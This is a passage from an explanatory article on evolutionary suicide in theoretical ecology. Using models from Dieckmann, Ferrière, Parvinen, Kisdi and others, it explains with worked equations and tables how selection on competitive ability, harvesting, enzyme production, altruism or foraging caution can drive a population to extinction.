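A mutant that cannot live at any density among its own kind can invade here because it is larger than its rivals. If α were the same for all sizes, the mutant's growth rate would depend only on its own size and the density, and for size 2.05 it would be negative at every density, including 1.25. Gyllenberg and Parvinen state that, in general, evolutionary suicide requires a mutant's fitness to depend explicitly on the residents' trait, and not only on the environment that the residents produce. They use this condition to prove that evolutionary suicide cannot occur in Gurtin–MacCamy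 models, a standard family of age-structured models in which birth and death rates depend on age and total numbers.

Fluctuating populations can go extinct in other ways, as in Parvinen and Dieckmann's models of optimizing selection and the chaotic population in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*.

### Collapse to a second stable density

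A fold does not have to end in extinction. Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi (2002), in *Ecological Bistability and Evolutionary Reversals under Asymmetrical Competition*, analysed a population with two stable densities, both above zero. In their main interpretation, a predator with a varied diet hunts the animals. With D for the density at which each animal's risk from the predator is highest, the growth rate per head of a population with competitive ability x is

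exp(−x) − aN − cN/(N² + D²)

The first term is reproduction, which falls as competitive ability rises. The second is mortality from competition, and the third is predation. Each animal's predation risk rises as density falls towards D, as with an ordinary Allee effect. Below D the risk falls again, which is the paper's simple way of representing predation risk that varies from place to place. This lower risk can stop a population's decline before it goes extinct.

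With the paper's standard values (a = 0.1, c = 1 and D = 0.75), its formulas give a single high density when x is below 0.29 and a single low density when x is above 0.49. Between those values, either density is possible. If a population in the high-density state evolves towards larger x, its density is 2.85 when x reaches 0.49. The high-density state then disappears, and density falls by 85% to 0.42.

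The outcome then depends on selection at the new density. The selection gradient is −exp(−x) + βN, and with β = 0.33 it is about +0.33 just before the crash and −0.47 just after it. With few rivals left, fecundity matters more, so competitive ability evolves back down and density slowly rises to 0.85. At x = 0.29 the low-density state disappears, the population jumps to a density of about 5.8, and escalation begins again. Without disturbance, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

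Weaker or stronger asymmetry ends the cycle. With β = 0.12, escalation stops while the population is still abundant. With β = 1.6, selection favours competitive ability even at the low density, so the population stays rare permanently. With the other parameters at their standard values, the formulas give endless cycles for β between about 0.21 and 0.87.

During the crash, a mutant just above x = 0.49 invades residents just below it and lowers their density. The mutant is at a disadvantage in the resulting sparse population and dies out, leaving the residents with the same trait as before but a fraction of their former numbers. Dercole and colleagues describe this as the resident striking back. The usual rule that a successful invader of small effect replaces the resident fails here because it assumes that the resident has only one stable density.

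The 2002 paper suggests that such cycles could contribute to the long swings in numbers of some fish. Scales in sea-floor sediment show that, over several thousand years, the Pacific sardine was at very low density more than 55% of the time, in phases of 10 to 200 years. The model requires body size to change along with abundance. The paper proposed using the sediment to check this but did not do so, and until someone does, the sardine is only a possible case of evolutionary collapse.

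If predation risk did not ease at low density, the lower stable state would be zero. Dercole and colleagues conclude that evolutionary suicide would then be "almost unavoidable". Selection reverses after the crash in both their population and the one in the worked example, but a population at a density of 0.42 survives long enough to respond.

### Why a smooth decline stops short of zero

Now remove the Allee effect from the worked example. Every animal achieves its full birth rate of 6 − x, so the stable density is N = 5 − x. It declines in a straight line and reaches zero at size 5. The gradient becomes

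g(x) = −1 + βN

This is zero at N = 1/β. With β = 0.6, the value at which the original population went extinct, escalation stops at size 3.33 and a density of 1.67. With β = 10, it stops at a density of 0.1. Stronger asymmetry leaves fewer animals, but no finite β drives their size to 5, because the advantage of beating rivals shrinks toward zero as rivals become fewer.

Dieckmann and Ferrière prove the same thing without assuming any particular kind of competition. Let xc be the trait value at which the stable density reaches zero, and let the population be viable at values above xc. Close to xc, the growth rate per head has the form

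r [(x − xc) − N/K]

where r and K are positive constants. The stable density is then K(x − xc), which falls smoothly to zero at xc.

Two facts determine the invasion fitness near this point. First, residents at xc have a density of zero, so a mutant among them has no rivals. Its growth rate is the one it would have in an empty habitat:

f(x′, xc) = r(x′ − xc)

Second, f(x, x) = 0, as in any settled population. Close to xc, invasion fitness is approximately a linear function of both traits, A(x′ − xc) + B(x − xc). The first fact requires A = r, and the second then requires B = −r. The result is

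f(x′, x) = r(x′ − x)

The gradient equals r, which is positive, so x increases and the population moves away from xc. Near zero density, the only mutants that spread are those that would grow faster in an empty habitat, and these are the same mutants that make the population more viable.

The Matsuda and Abrams population can shrink forever without contradicting this proof, since it reaches zero only at infinite body size. The proof also doesn't rule out extinction caused by other species. In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, the predator dies out after crossing a smooth boundary, the trait value at which a competitor becomes able to invade. The predator's density is still well above zero at that boundary.

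### The exception for pathogens

Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found a case in which evolution reduces a population smoothly to zero. In their model of a pathogen and its host, each host meets a fixed number of others in a given time, however few hosts there are. This is a good approximation for sexually transmitted infections, because animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce, and for infections in herds, because a smaller herd crowds into a smaller area.

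The evolving trait is virulence, v, the rate at which the disease kills infected hosts. A more virulent strain also has a higher transmission rate, T(v). If s is the fraction of hosts that are still susceptible and μ(N) is the hosts' death rate from other causes, a mutant strain with virulence v′ has the invasion fitness

f(v′, v) = T(v′) s − μ(N) − v′

In the animal models, the number of rivals a mutant meets falls to zero as density approaches zero. But a mutant strain competes with infections that the resident strain has already established, and the share of hosts with these infections does not fall to zero as the host population shrinks. The resident strain may infect 60% of hosts whether there are a million of them or a hundred. The susceptible fraction therefore approaches a limit below 1, so selection among strains continues almost unchanged while the hosts disappear.

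The earlier proofs assumed, without stating it, that invasion fitness is defined when the population is extinct. That assumption fails here because, with no hosts left, the susceptible fraction is zero divided by zero. The mutant's growth rate in an empty habitat, which is the first fact in the proof, is therefore undefined.

The formula for f also has no term for the hosts' births. A strain that sterilizes its hosts reduces the future supply of susceptible hosts, but every strain shares that loss, so selection does not limit the sterilization.

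In one set of examples, infected hosts have half the normal birth rate and T(v) = 10v/(1 + v). If few hosts die of other causes, mild strains evolve towards a virulence of 0.84 and the host survives. Strains that start above 6.25 evolve downwards, and the host population shrinks to zero as they reach 6.25. Falling virulence causes this extinction because infected hosts live longer and infect more of the others, until too few healthy hosts remain to sustain the birth rate. Boldin and Kisdi are particularly concerned about this route to extinction when a pathogen jumps to a new host species, in which it may at first be very virulent.

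Higher mortality from causes other than infection removes the outcome in which the host survives. In the model, raising the background death rate of a sparse host population from 0.01 to 0.8 makes mild strains evolve past a critical virulence of just under 0.9, and the host dies out.

How far the exception applies outside the model depends on how the number of contacts changes at the lowest densities. If contacts fall to zero along with the hosts, as they eventually must when the last few animals cannot find one another, nearly all hosts become susceptible and the original proof holds again, unless there is an Allee effect. But contacts may stay constant until evolution has reduced the population to a handful of hosts, which can then die out by chance.

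### Chance extinction

Differential equations treat a population as a continuous quantity, but a real population consists of individuals that die and reproduce at unpredictable times, so a small one can die out by chance. If a density of 1 corresponds to 50 animals, the population without an Allee effect starts with 250, and when β is 10, escalation halts with 5 left. Births and deaths are equally frequent in a settled population, so each animal has an even chance of dying before it next reproduces. The chance that all 5 die before reproducing is 1 in 32. For 250 animals, it is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵.

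This calculation leaves out most of the ways a small population can die out, such as several poor years in a row, so the real risk is higher. The risk also recurs for as long as the population stays small. A deterministic model may therefore correctly predict that selection never takes the population to zero and still be a poor guide to whether it survives. The extinctions in Mathias and Kisdi's 2002 individual-based model are chance extinctions of this kind.

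Chance extinction needs no threshold, and it leaves more time for something to prevent it because the population becomes visibly rare first. In the worked example, by contrast, the population still has over a quarter of its original density when the fatal mutant appears.

### Why evolution slows as numbers fall

The earlier equation dx/dt = ½ μ σ² N(x) g(x), called the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, describes how fast a population approaches any of these outcomes.

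Each factor comes from one step in the replacement of residents by mutants. If each resident produces young at the rate B, the population produces mutants at the rate μBN. Half of these differ from their parents in the direction that selection does not favour and disappear, which gives the factor ½. A mutant that differs by a small amount δ in the favoured direction has the invasion fitness gδ. Most of these mutants also disappear, because a single animal may die early even if it has good genes. The chance that a mutant's descendants replace the residents is about gδ/B, and when they do, the population's trait changes by δ. Multiplying the rate, the chance and the change gives μNgδ², since B cancels, and the average of δ² is the variance σ².

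In the worked example with β = 0.6, density falls from 3.73 to 1 between size 0 and size 2, and the gradient falls from 1.45 to 0.10. Evolution at size 2 is therefore about 54 times slower than at the start, but the population still reaches the boundary in a finite time. In a species whose density N declines smoothly to zero, evolution comes to a standstill.

A species that evolves more slowly as it becomes rarer is in danger when another species causes its decline. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a predator that can catch its prey only if its traits match theirs, for example if its mouthparts are the right size. As the prey evolve away, the predators become rarer, produce fewer mutants and can no longer keep up. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (2021) finds the same pattern in a model of both species. Near the extinction boundary, the predator's trait hardly changes,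 while the prey's trait continues to evolve until the predator is gone. Faster evolution in the prey makes this outcome more likely. The paper calls it "evolutionary murder" because the prey's adaptation drives the predator extinct.

### Sexual populations

The canonical equation assumes that a population can evolve only as new mutations arise. Sexual populations already contain many variants, and recombination keeps producing new combinations of them. Dieckmann and Ferrière consider two ways this could matter. A population might run out of useful variation as it nears the boundary, which would slow its evolution but not prevent extinction unless mutation stopped altogether. Or it might have so much variation that its largest members are already beyond the boundary. These leave few young, which reduces competition for the rest, and the population can persist for a time close to extinction.

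The second effect seems to conflict with Ferriere and Legendre's view that low genetic variation may protect against evolutionary suicide, but the two claims apply to different stages. Variation speeds up a population's approach to the boundary, but once the population is there, a wide spread of types delays extinction.

To test whether sexual reproduction prevents the extinction, Dieckmann and Ferrière simulated a population in which ten genes determined the competitive trait. The birth rate fell at low population density (an Allee effect), and carrying capacity was highest at a trait value of 0. The population evolved past this value and reached the extinction boundary at about 1.5.

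The rule from the worked example predicts this result. For a population without variation, their formulas give a selection gradient proportional to 2.5 − x, so escalation would stop at x = 2.5. But the population reaches the boundary at 1.5 first, with about 160 animals left from a peak of 1,340. If competition had been weaker, with an asymmetry below 1.5 instead of 2.5, escalation would have stopped before the boundary under the same formulas.

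## How does selection lead consumers to exhaust the resource they live on?

The snails in the lake died out because they ate too much, without having to harm one another directly. Parvinen and Dieckmann modeled such a population. Its consumers live on a living resource, and selection acts on how intensively each one harvests it. In one version of the model, crowded consumers also kill one another. In the other, they affect one another only through the food. Both populations go extinct, but an observer would see different signs beforehand.

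### The harvesting model

The resource has density N and the consumers have density C. For a population with a single harvesting intensity s, the two densities change at the rates

dN/dt = N [aN/(1 + N) − d − hN] − sNC

dC/dt = C [esN − m − qC]

The resource's birth rate per head, aN/(1 + N), falls when the resource is sparse, which is an Allee effect. Its death rate is d plus a crowding term hN, and the consumers remove a further sNC. The consumers turn what they eat into offspring with efficiency e, and they die at rate m from causes unrelated to crowding and at rate qC from direct competition.

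Parvinen and Dieckmann set a = 18, d = 1, h = 8, e = 0.9 and m = 0.1. Without consumers, the resource then settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125, and dies out if it starts below. Its growth rate per head reaches a maximum of 1 at a density of 0.5. Consumers take sC per head of resource, so the resource dies out if sC stays above 1.

A rare mutant with intensity s′ has the invasion fitness es′N − m − qC. For the settled residents the same expression is zero, so subtracting it gives

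f(s′, s) = eN(s′ − s)

Harvesting harder carries no fitness penalty in this model, so as long as any resource is left, the selection gradient, eN, is positive and a mutant that harvests harder always invades. If the densities fluctuate, N is the long-run average resource density.

### Extinction with direct competition

With q = 6, direct competition keeps the consumers sparse. For a given s, the equations then have two states in which both species hold steady, one stable and one unstable. The unstable state lies on the line between starting densities that lead to recovery and those that lead to extinction.

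| Harvesting intensity s | Resource, stable state | Consumers, stable state | Resource, unstable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

At s = 3, for example, a mutant with an intensity of 3.1 increases at a rate of 0.06. Harvesting intensifies in this way until s ≈ 4.28, where the stable and unstable states meet and vanish in a catastrophic bifurcation. Any population that harvests more intensely than this exhausts the resource and then starves.

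The resource is still at a density of 0.29 when this happens, more than twice what it would need to survive without consumers. This is not enough while the consumers are still eating it.

For most of this process, the number of consumers is a poor indicator of the coming collapse. It increases until s is about 3.1, because harvesting harder at first brings in more food than it destroys. It then declines by about 40% before the collapse.

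### Extinction without direct competition

Now let q = 0. Consumers hold steady only if esN equals m, so the resource must be at the density

N = m/(es) = 0.111/s

Each harvesting intensity allows only one such density, so the stable equilibrium has no second equilibrium to collide with. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved in 2001 that a collision of two equilibria cannot cause evolutionary suicide when the environment affects fitness through a single quantity. The population still goes extinct, but through a different mechanism.

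Odo Diekmann's *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (2004) described this route before Parvinen and Ulf Dieckmann's 2013 paper. Diekmann credits the example to Parvinen, who devised it in response to Diekmann's "provocative remarks". The stages below use the parameters from the 2013 paper.

Below s = 0.111, the consumers cannot survive even on an untouched resource. Between 0.111 and 0.222, both species settle at steady densities. At s = 0.222, the resource is down to 0.5, the density at which it grows fastest per head. Above that density, a small dip speeds up the resource's growth per head and corrects itself, but below it a dip slows that growth and gets deeper. The two populations then cycle instead of settling. The resource falls until enough consumers have starved, recovers while they are few, and falls again once they have multiplied.

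Direct competition suppresses such cycles because when consumers become too numerous, they kill one another before they deplete the resource. This is why the population with q = 6 could hold steady with the resource at 0.29.

As s rises further, the cycle's swings widen and its period lengthens. When consumers are scarce, the resource recovers to nearly 1 and stays there while they slowly multiply. They overshoot, the resource crashes towards 0.125, and most of the consumers starve. If the resource stays above 0.125, it recovers and the cycle starts again. At s ≈ 0.2238, the crash takes it exactly to 0.125. At any higher s, the resource falls below 0.125 and continues to zero, even though hardly any consumers are left to eat it.

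Mathematicians call this change a global bifurcation because it depends on the whole cycle, not just on behavior near a steady state. Measuring the average resource density would not reveal it. The consumers neither gain nor lose over a full cycle, so the average is still m/(es). Just before the collapse, that is about 0.50, four times the survival threshold of 0.125, because the resource spends long periods near 1 and long periods just above the threshold.

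The population without direct competition collapses at about a nineteenth of the harvesting intensity that the population with it reaches. Each consumer takes far less, but consumers are much more numerous. Their density is 4.5 when the cycles begin, compared with 0.17 when the other population collapses. Fighting kills consumers, but in this model it also protects their food by keeping their density low.

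The Allee effect is essential to both extinctions. If the resource's growth rate per head were simply 1 − N, with no threshold, and q were still zero, both species would settle at steady densities for every s above 0.111. The consumers' density would fall from 2.25 at s = 0.222 to 0.43 at s = 2.22, but it would approach zero only as s became infinite, so this would be evolutionary deterioration rather than evolutionary suicide.

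Whether the resource survives also depends on the strength of the Allee effect. *The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability* (2024) models a shared resource whose users either cooperate or overharvest. With a mild Allee effect, the resource could persist with very few cooperators if it started at a high enough level, but with a strong one it was in danger even when cooperators were fairly common.

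### Optimizing selection creates the worst environment

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, worked out when selection is optimizing, so that evolution always increases some function of the trait. Let E be the environment, meaning everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction. Selection is optimizing if and only if there is a function φ of the trait and a function ψ of the environment such that a type with trait x increases exactly when

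φ(x) + ψ(E) > 0

and decreases when the sum is negative. All that matters about the environment is then a single number, ψ(E), and a higher value is better for every type.

Residents neither increase nor decrease in the environment they create, so ψ(E) = −φ(x) there. A mutant can invade only if its φ is higher than theirs, so ψ(E) is lower once it has replaced them. Evolution therefore minimizes the quality of the environment as it maximizes φ, which is the pessimization principle. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) conclude in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that "the worst attainable world" remains in the end, along with the types that can just cope with it.

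For consumers that do not compete directly, φ is the harvesting intensity s and ψ is −m/(eN), which falls as the resource becomes scarcer. Consumers with s = 0.15 hold the resource at a density of 0.741. A mutant with s = 0.16 increases at that density, at a rate of 0.0067, and eventually reduces the resource to 0.694. That is too little to sustain the old type, which declines at a rate of 0.0063 and is replaced by the mutant.

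Ecologists call this result the R* rule, which David Tilman formulated. R* is the resource density at which a consumer's births balance its deaths. If a single resource limits several consumers, the one with the lowest R* excludes the rest, because it can still grow at densities where the others starve. In the harvesting model R* is m/(es), so the consumer that harvests hardest has the lowest R*.

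Parvinen and Dieckmann class the model with direct competition as non-optimizing because fitness in it depends on two quantities, N and C. By the test of Metz and colleagues, however, this model is optimizing too, because a mutant increases exactly when s′ exceeds a single number, (m + qC)/(eN). The main finding holds under either classification, since optimizing selection still ends in extinction. But if both models are optimizing, that property does not determine how a population goes extinct. Two states can collide in the model with direct competition because the same value of (m + qC)/(eN) can arise from much food and many rivals or from little food and few rivals.

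Optimizing selection is also less common than it may look. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe optimization principles as exceptions that appear often in textbooks because modellers simplify their models to make the mathematics easier.

### Why the most efficient consumer is not safe

Under the pessimization principle, the winner is the type that can survive in the worst environment. This seems to guarantee survival, and the winner does survive in Diekmann's example of a chemostat, a laboratory vessel in which microbes grow on a nutrient. A pump adds fresh nutrient solution and removes the mixture, including microbes, at the same constant rate. The trait is the efficiency η with which the microbes turn nutrient into new microbes. More efficient types can maintain their numbers at a lower nutrient concentration, so selection raises η and the nutrient becomes scarcer.

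Diekmann's equations imply that the density of microbes settles at

X = η(S₀ − S)

where S₀ is the nutrient concentration in the inflow and S is the concentration left in the vessel. Suppose that S₀ is 10, η is 0.5 and the residents break even at S = 2, which gives X = 4. A mutant with η = 0.625 takes over. If uptake is proportional to concentration, S falls to 1.6 and X rises to 5.25. The environment is worse and the population is larger.

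The pump delivers the same amount of nutrient however little is left in the vessel, but a living resource has to regrow from what the consumers leave. Parvinen and Dieckmann therefore restate the R* rule as "the consumer that uses the resource most efficiently wins", and point out that this consumer may be too efficient. The rule compares consumers at steady resource levels and doesn't predict whether the resource can persist once the winner has taken over.

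Harvesting has no downside for the consumer in their model, which may be why it escalates. In *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants*, Bernhard, Grognard and colleagues (2010) studied consumers that give up egg-laying time to feed. These consumers live for one season, during which the resource does not regrow. A consumer's reserves grow while it feeds and shrink otherwise, and it lays eggs in proportion to its reserves.

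The feeding schedule that produces the most eggs for the whole population includes a period when all consumers feed only part of the time to spare the food. A rare mutant that feeds full-time during that period lays more eggs than the others, because it eats the food they are saving and is too rare to deplete it. Bernhard and colleagues then derived a schedule that conserves less of the resource but that no mutant can beat. They state that consumers following this schedule always end in evolutionary suicide over successive seasons, while the cooperative schedule can let both species persist. But their paper analyses only a single season and leaves the proof of the long-term claim to later work.

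Selection can also exhaust the resource when many types are present from the start, rather than arising one at a time by mutation. *Using mathematical modeling to ask meaningful biological questions* (2018) discusses a model of such a population, in which some types deplete a shared resource and others restore it. Types that take more grow faster in the short term, and their growth is likely to destroy the resource.

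### Selection for faster growth can end in chaos

Parvinen and Dieckmann's other example has no separate resource. It modifies the Ricker model, a standard equation for populations that breed once a year, in which crowding lowers each animal's reproduction. If N is this year's density, next year's density is

N(t+1) = s N(t)² exp(−kN(t))

Each animal leaves sN exp(−kN) offspring, where the evolving trait s is now a growth rate and k measures the effect of crowding. The factor N represents the difficulty of finding a mate when animals are sparse. The similar model in the first section lacked this factor, so its wide population swings made extinction more likely but never certain.

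A mutant with growth rate s′ leaves s′/s times as many offspring as a resident every year, regardless of population density. Selection is therefore frequency-independent, and it is optimizing because the highest s always wins. The environment affects fitness only through the long-run average of ln N − kN, which evolution lowers.

With k = 1, a population needs an s of at least 2.72 to persist. Its steady density is 1 at that point and increases to 3 as s rises to 6.70, so selection for faster growth benefits the population at first. Above 6.70, the steady density is no longer stable. As s increases further, the population first alternates between high and low years, then repeats a pattern every four years, then every eight, and eventually fluctuates chaotically, without repeating.

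The fluctuations become dangerous because a crash follows a dense year. The largest possible population, 0.54s, comes after a year with a density of 2. The next table gives the density one year after that peak and the threshold below which mates are too scarce for the population to recover.

| Growth rate s | Highest peak | Density one year later | Extinction threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.31 | 0.11 |
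| 15 | 8.1 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 19.63 | 10.6 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

Faster growth lowers the density after a peak much more than it lowers the threshold. At s ≈ 19.63 the two are equal. Above that value, the highest peaks lead to a crash from which the population cannot recover. Extinction may not be immediate, because only a year with a density close to 2 produces such a peak. A population that has evolved past this value can therefore fluctuate for a long time and look no different from one that has not.

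### How the trait works in the individual

The modified Ricker model treats s as a single number, but several traits could change it, and their effects may differ. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, derived a yearly model of this kind from how individuals harvest a resource, find mates and produce eggs within the year. Two individual traits, egg survival and harvesting effort, affect the factor that multiplies population growth.

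Selection favours both higher egg survival and higher harvest effort. As egg survival rises, the population goes through cycles and chaos to evolutionary suicide, as in the 2013 model. Rising harvest effort only rescales the densities, without changing the pattern of fluctuations, and the population then dies out by chance.

In the modified Ricker equation, a trait might only rescale population density. If it multiplied both s and k by ten, every density would fall to a tenth of its former value, and the peaks and troughs would come in the same years. A population that had swung between 500 and 10,000 animals would swing between 50 and 1,000. No bifurcation would occur, but if s and k kept increasing in proportion, the troughs would eventually contain so few animals that bad luck could kill them all. Parvinen concludes that evolutionary predictions should start from traits of individuals.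 Fitting an equation to yearly counts would not show which of the two traits was evolving.

Trade-offs can also reverse the result. Gyllenberg and colleagues analyse a different yearly model, in which each animal leaves a/(1 + cN)ᵇ offspring, where a is reproduction in good years, b is the sensitivity to crowding, and c is each animal's effect on the environment. Evolution maximizes ln(a)/b. This value is 1.15 for a type with a = 100 and b = 4, whose population fluctuates. It is 2.30 for a type with a = 10 and b = 1, whose population is steady, so the second type invades and replaces the first.

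If higher reproduction in good years reduces an animal's ability to cope with bad ones, evolution in this model generally leads to stable populations. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this "evolution away from chaos". The route to extinction at s = 19.63 therefore depends on faster growth having little or no such drawback, and most organisms probably cannot increase their reproduction sevenfold without doing worse in some other way.

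### Warning signs

When two equilibria collide, as in the harvesting model with direct competition, Parvinen and Dieckmann expect densities to fall smoothly before the extinction. A manager who saw such a decline might act on it without knowing the cause, but would see it later by counting consumers than by counting the resource. The resource declines from the start, whereas the consumers become more numerous until s is about 3.1 and decline only in the last third or so of the way to 4.28. The decline also does not show how close extinction is, because the resource is still at 0.29 when the stable state vanishes.

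Without direct competition, a gradual decline is not a reliable signal of approaching evolutionary suicide. The consumers' density peaks at 5.2 and is still 4.5 when the cycles begin. The resource has fallen to half its natural density by then, which may not look alarming. The pattern of fluctuation does change, and Parvinen and Dieckmann propose growing swings and changes in their period as the warning signal.

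How early that signal comes depends heavily on the model. The harvested resource begins to cycle at s = 0.2222 and is lost at 0.2238, a 0.7% increase in harvesting intensity that a single ordinary mutation could skip. In the modified Ricker model, fluctuations begin at s = 6.70 and extinction follows at 19.63, after the growth rate has nearly tripled. Fluctuations are hard to use as a warning there because they go on for so long without doing any harm. The population size at the troughs would be more informative, since it falls from about 12 times the extinction threshold at s = 10 to 4 times at s = 15. But an observer would have to know the threshold, which is hard to measure in a population that has never fallen below it.

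A population can also collapse while its stable state still exists. *Frequency-induced Tipping* (2026) lists several known causes, including random disturbances and shocks that arrive at a vulnerable phase of a cycle. It adds another using a predator–prey model, in which regular variation in conditions destroys one or both species if its period matches the system's rhythm. The cycling consumers would be vulnerable to shocks whenever their resource was near 0.125, since a storm with an intensity below 0.2238 could then eliminate the resource.

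*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) describes a predator and a prey with a strong Allee effect under steadily changing conditions. If conditions change faster than a critical rate, the two populations fall behind their shifting stable state and die out. Adaptive dynamics excludes this possibility by assuming that populations settle between mutations. If harvesting intensity evolved faster than the resource could adjust, the consumers might die out before they reached the boundary that adaptive dynamics predicts.

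## Which other traits can evolve until a population fails?

In the models described so far, selection favours animals that fight harder or eat more. Selection can also destroy a population by reducing a trait that all its members depend on, such as helping, foraging or migrating. Adaptation in one species can eliminate another, and two partner species can evolve to damage each other until both die out.

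### Microbes that stop making a shared enzyme

Some microbes live on food that they cannot absorb until an enzyme has digested it outside the cell. A cell uses its own resources to make the enzyme, but every cell nearby can absorb the digested food. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, modelled two types of microbe that live on such food.

Undigested nutrient flows into the vessel, and everything in it, including enzyme and microbes, washes out at the rate D. Producers put a fraction q of the food they absorb into growth and the rest into enzyme. Cheaters make no enzyme and put everything into growth. If F is the rate at which a cheater grows on the digested food currently available, the two types change at these rates per head:

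producers: qF − D

cheaters: F − D

If q = 0.8 and D = 1, producers alone settle where F is 1.25, because they then grow as fast as they wash out. Cheaters that arrive among them increase at a rate of 0.25. Once the cheaters have eaten the digested food down to the level where F is 1, their numbers hold steady, but the producers decline at a rate of 0.2. The enzyme then washes out faster than the remaining producers can replace it, the digested food runs out, and the cheaters wash out too.

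Schuster and colleagues proved that any initial number of cheaters, however small, drives both types extinct. The proof assumes little beyond the facts that growth requires digested food and digestion requires the enzyme. It holds even if the flow rate and nutrient supply fluctuate within limits.

Without cheaters, producers can persist, but only if the vessel starts with some enzyme or digested food. When producers are scarce, they make too little enzyme to feed themselves, which is an Allee effect. With the paper's simulation parameters, the equations have a stable state at a producer density of 0.58 and an unstable one at 0.005.

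The theorem concerns a cheater that makes no enzyme at all, which would take one large mutation. The same equations also show what happens if enzyme production declines gradually. Among residents that put a fraction q into growth, a mutant that puts in q′ has the invasion fitness

f(q′, q) = D(q′ − q)/q

Selection therefore always favours making slightly less enzyme. A population that spends 20% of its food on enzyme has the density of 0.58 given above. Its density is 0.42 at 10% and 0.10 at about 6.4%. The stable and unstable states meet in a fold at this last point, and a population that makes any less enzyme dies out.

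Both results assume a well-stirred vessel, where producers get no more of the food they digest than cheaters do. Cheaters have destroyed laboratory cultures in a few experiments, but cooperation often survives.

### Animals that stop helping their neighbours

Cheaters do less well where animals live among their relatives. *The Adaptive Dynamics of Altruism in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations* (Le Galliard, Ferriere and Dieckmann, 2003) models a network of sites, each with room for one animal. Animals can move, or place their young, only into empty neighbouring sites. An animal that invests an amount u in helping raises each neighbour's birth rate by u/n, where n is the number of neighbouring sites. Helping and moving both lower an animal's own birth rate.

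When animals rarely move, their neighbours are mostly relatives, so helpers mostly help other helpers. Movement mixes helpers with cheaters. In species where each extra bit of help harms the helper only slightly more than the last, a high level of altruism evolves if the animals move little, and almost none if they move a lot. A highly altruistic species is in danger when a change in its environment makes it more mobile.

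Suppose an animal that stays put has a birth rate of 1.5 without help and a death rate of 1. If conditions force it to move more, and this lowers its birth rate by 0.7 to 0.8, its neighbours' help must add at least 0.2 for births to match deaths. But a mutant that helps slightly less gives up less itself and still receives the full help of the animals around it. Dieckmann and Ferrière explain that such mutants spread until there is too little altruism to sustain the population. Each animal also receives less help as the population thins, because empty sites contain no helpers.

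Le Galliard and colleagues conjecture that this process may contribute to the rarity of social species. Their result depends on how an individual's loss of fitness rises as it helps more. If that loss accelerates rapidly, the level of altruism that evolves decreases smoothly as mobility increases.

### Prey that become too cautious

An animal that spends less time foraging has fewer young but is also less exposed to predators. In the model that Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994, selection favours this caution until the prey die out. As Vitale and Kisdi restate it, prey at density n have the growth rate per head

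B(c) − d − δn − cβp/(1 + cβhn)

Here c is foraging effort, and B(c) is the birth rate, which rises with foraging but levels off. Prey die from causes other than predation at the rate d + δn. The last term is predation by p predators, where β is the capture rate and h is the time a predator needs to eat and digest one animal.

The fraction of predators that are hunting, rather than handling earlier kills, is 1/(1 + cβhn). It rises as prey become scarcer or harder to catch, which produces the Allee effect. If handling took no time, h would be zero and the effect would disappear.

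The next table applies the formula to one of the 1994 examples, in which B(c) = c/(1 + c), d = 0.1, δ = 0.25, β = h = 1 and p = 0.45.

| Foraging effort c | Stable prey density | Threshold density | Predators hunting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.54 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 29% |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 1.584 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 47% |

In a population with an effort of 1.6, a mutant with an effort of 1.5 has a birth rate 0.015 lower and a death rate from predation 0.020 lower. The mutant therefore spreads, although a population of such mutants cannot persist at any density. Populations with an effort between 0.33 and 0.67 could survive at low density, but small mutations cannot carry the prey across the gap to that range.

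Selection for caution becomes stronger as the prey decline. The selection gradient is −0.010 at an effort of 4 and −0.052 at 1.6, about five times as steep. Each cautious animal occupies less of the predators' time, which leaves more predators hunting the others and increases the advantage of caution. In Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model of body size, by contrast, falling density weakened selection for the harmful trait and could stop it in time to prevent extinction.

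Vitale and Kisdi prove that the opposite change, selection for more foraging, cannot drive the prey extinct in this model, whatever the shape of the birth-rate curve. Their result covers an animal's general level of activity, but not hiding from a predator it has noticed.

The model treats the predator as a generalist, whose numbers stay the same however few of these prey remain. A specialist that eats nothing else would starve as the prey became harder to catch. If each kill yields α young and predators die at the rate μ, a specialist population holds steady only when

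αcβn/(1 + cβhn) = μ

For a given foraging effort, only one prey density n satisfies this equation, so no fold is possible, as with the harvesters that did not compete directly. Vitale and Kisdi mention an exception found by Berec and colleagues in 2018. If scarce prey also have trouble finding mates, even a specialist can drive the prey to evolutionary suicide.

Vitale and Kisdi find that a predator that eats a second prey species is dangerous in this way only if it hunts the two species in separate places or at different times of day. If it catches whatever it meets in a single habitat, the common species takes up its time and so protects the rare one as well.

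Evolution can also remove the conditions that keep a species from evolving to extinction. In one of Vitale and Kisdi's examples, one prey species supports so many predators that a second cannot establish itself. The first species cannot evolve to extinction while it is the predators' only food. But as it evolves to be more cautious, predator numbers fall and the second species establishes itself. The predators can now eat the second species too, and the first continues to evolve until it dies out.

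### Animals that stop migrating

*Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations* (Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2002) models many local populations linked by migration. Some migrants die on the way. Catastrophes occasionally kill every animal in a patch of habitat but leave the patch habitable, so the network needs migrants to resettle empty patches. If migration is dangerous enough, however, selection favours animals that don't migrate.

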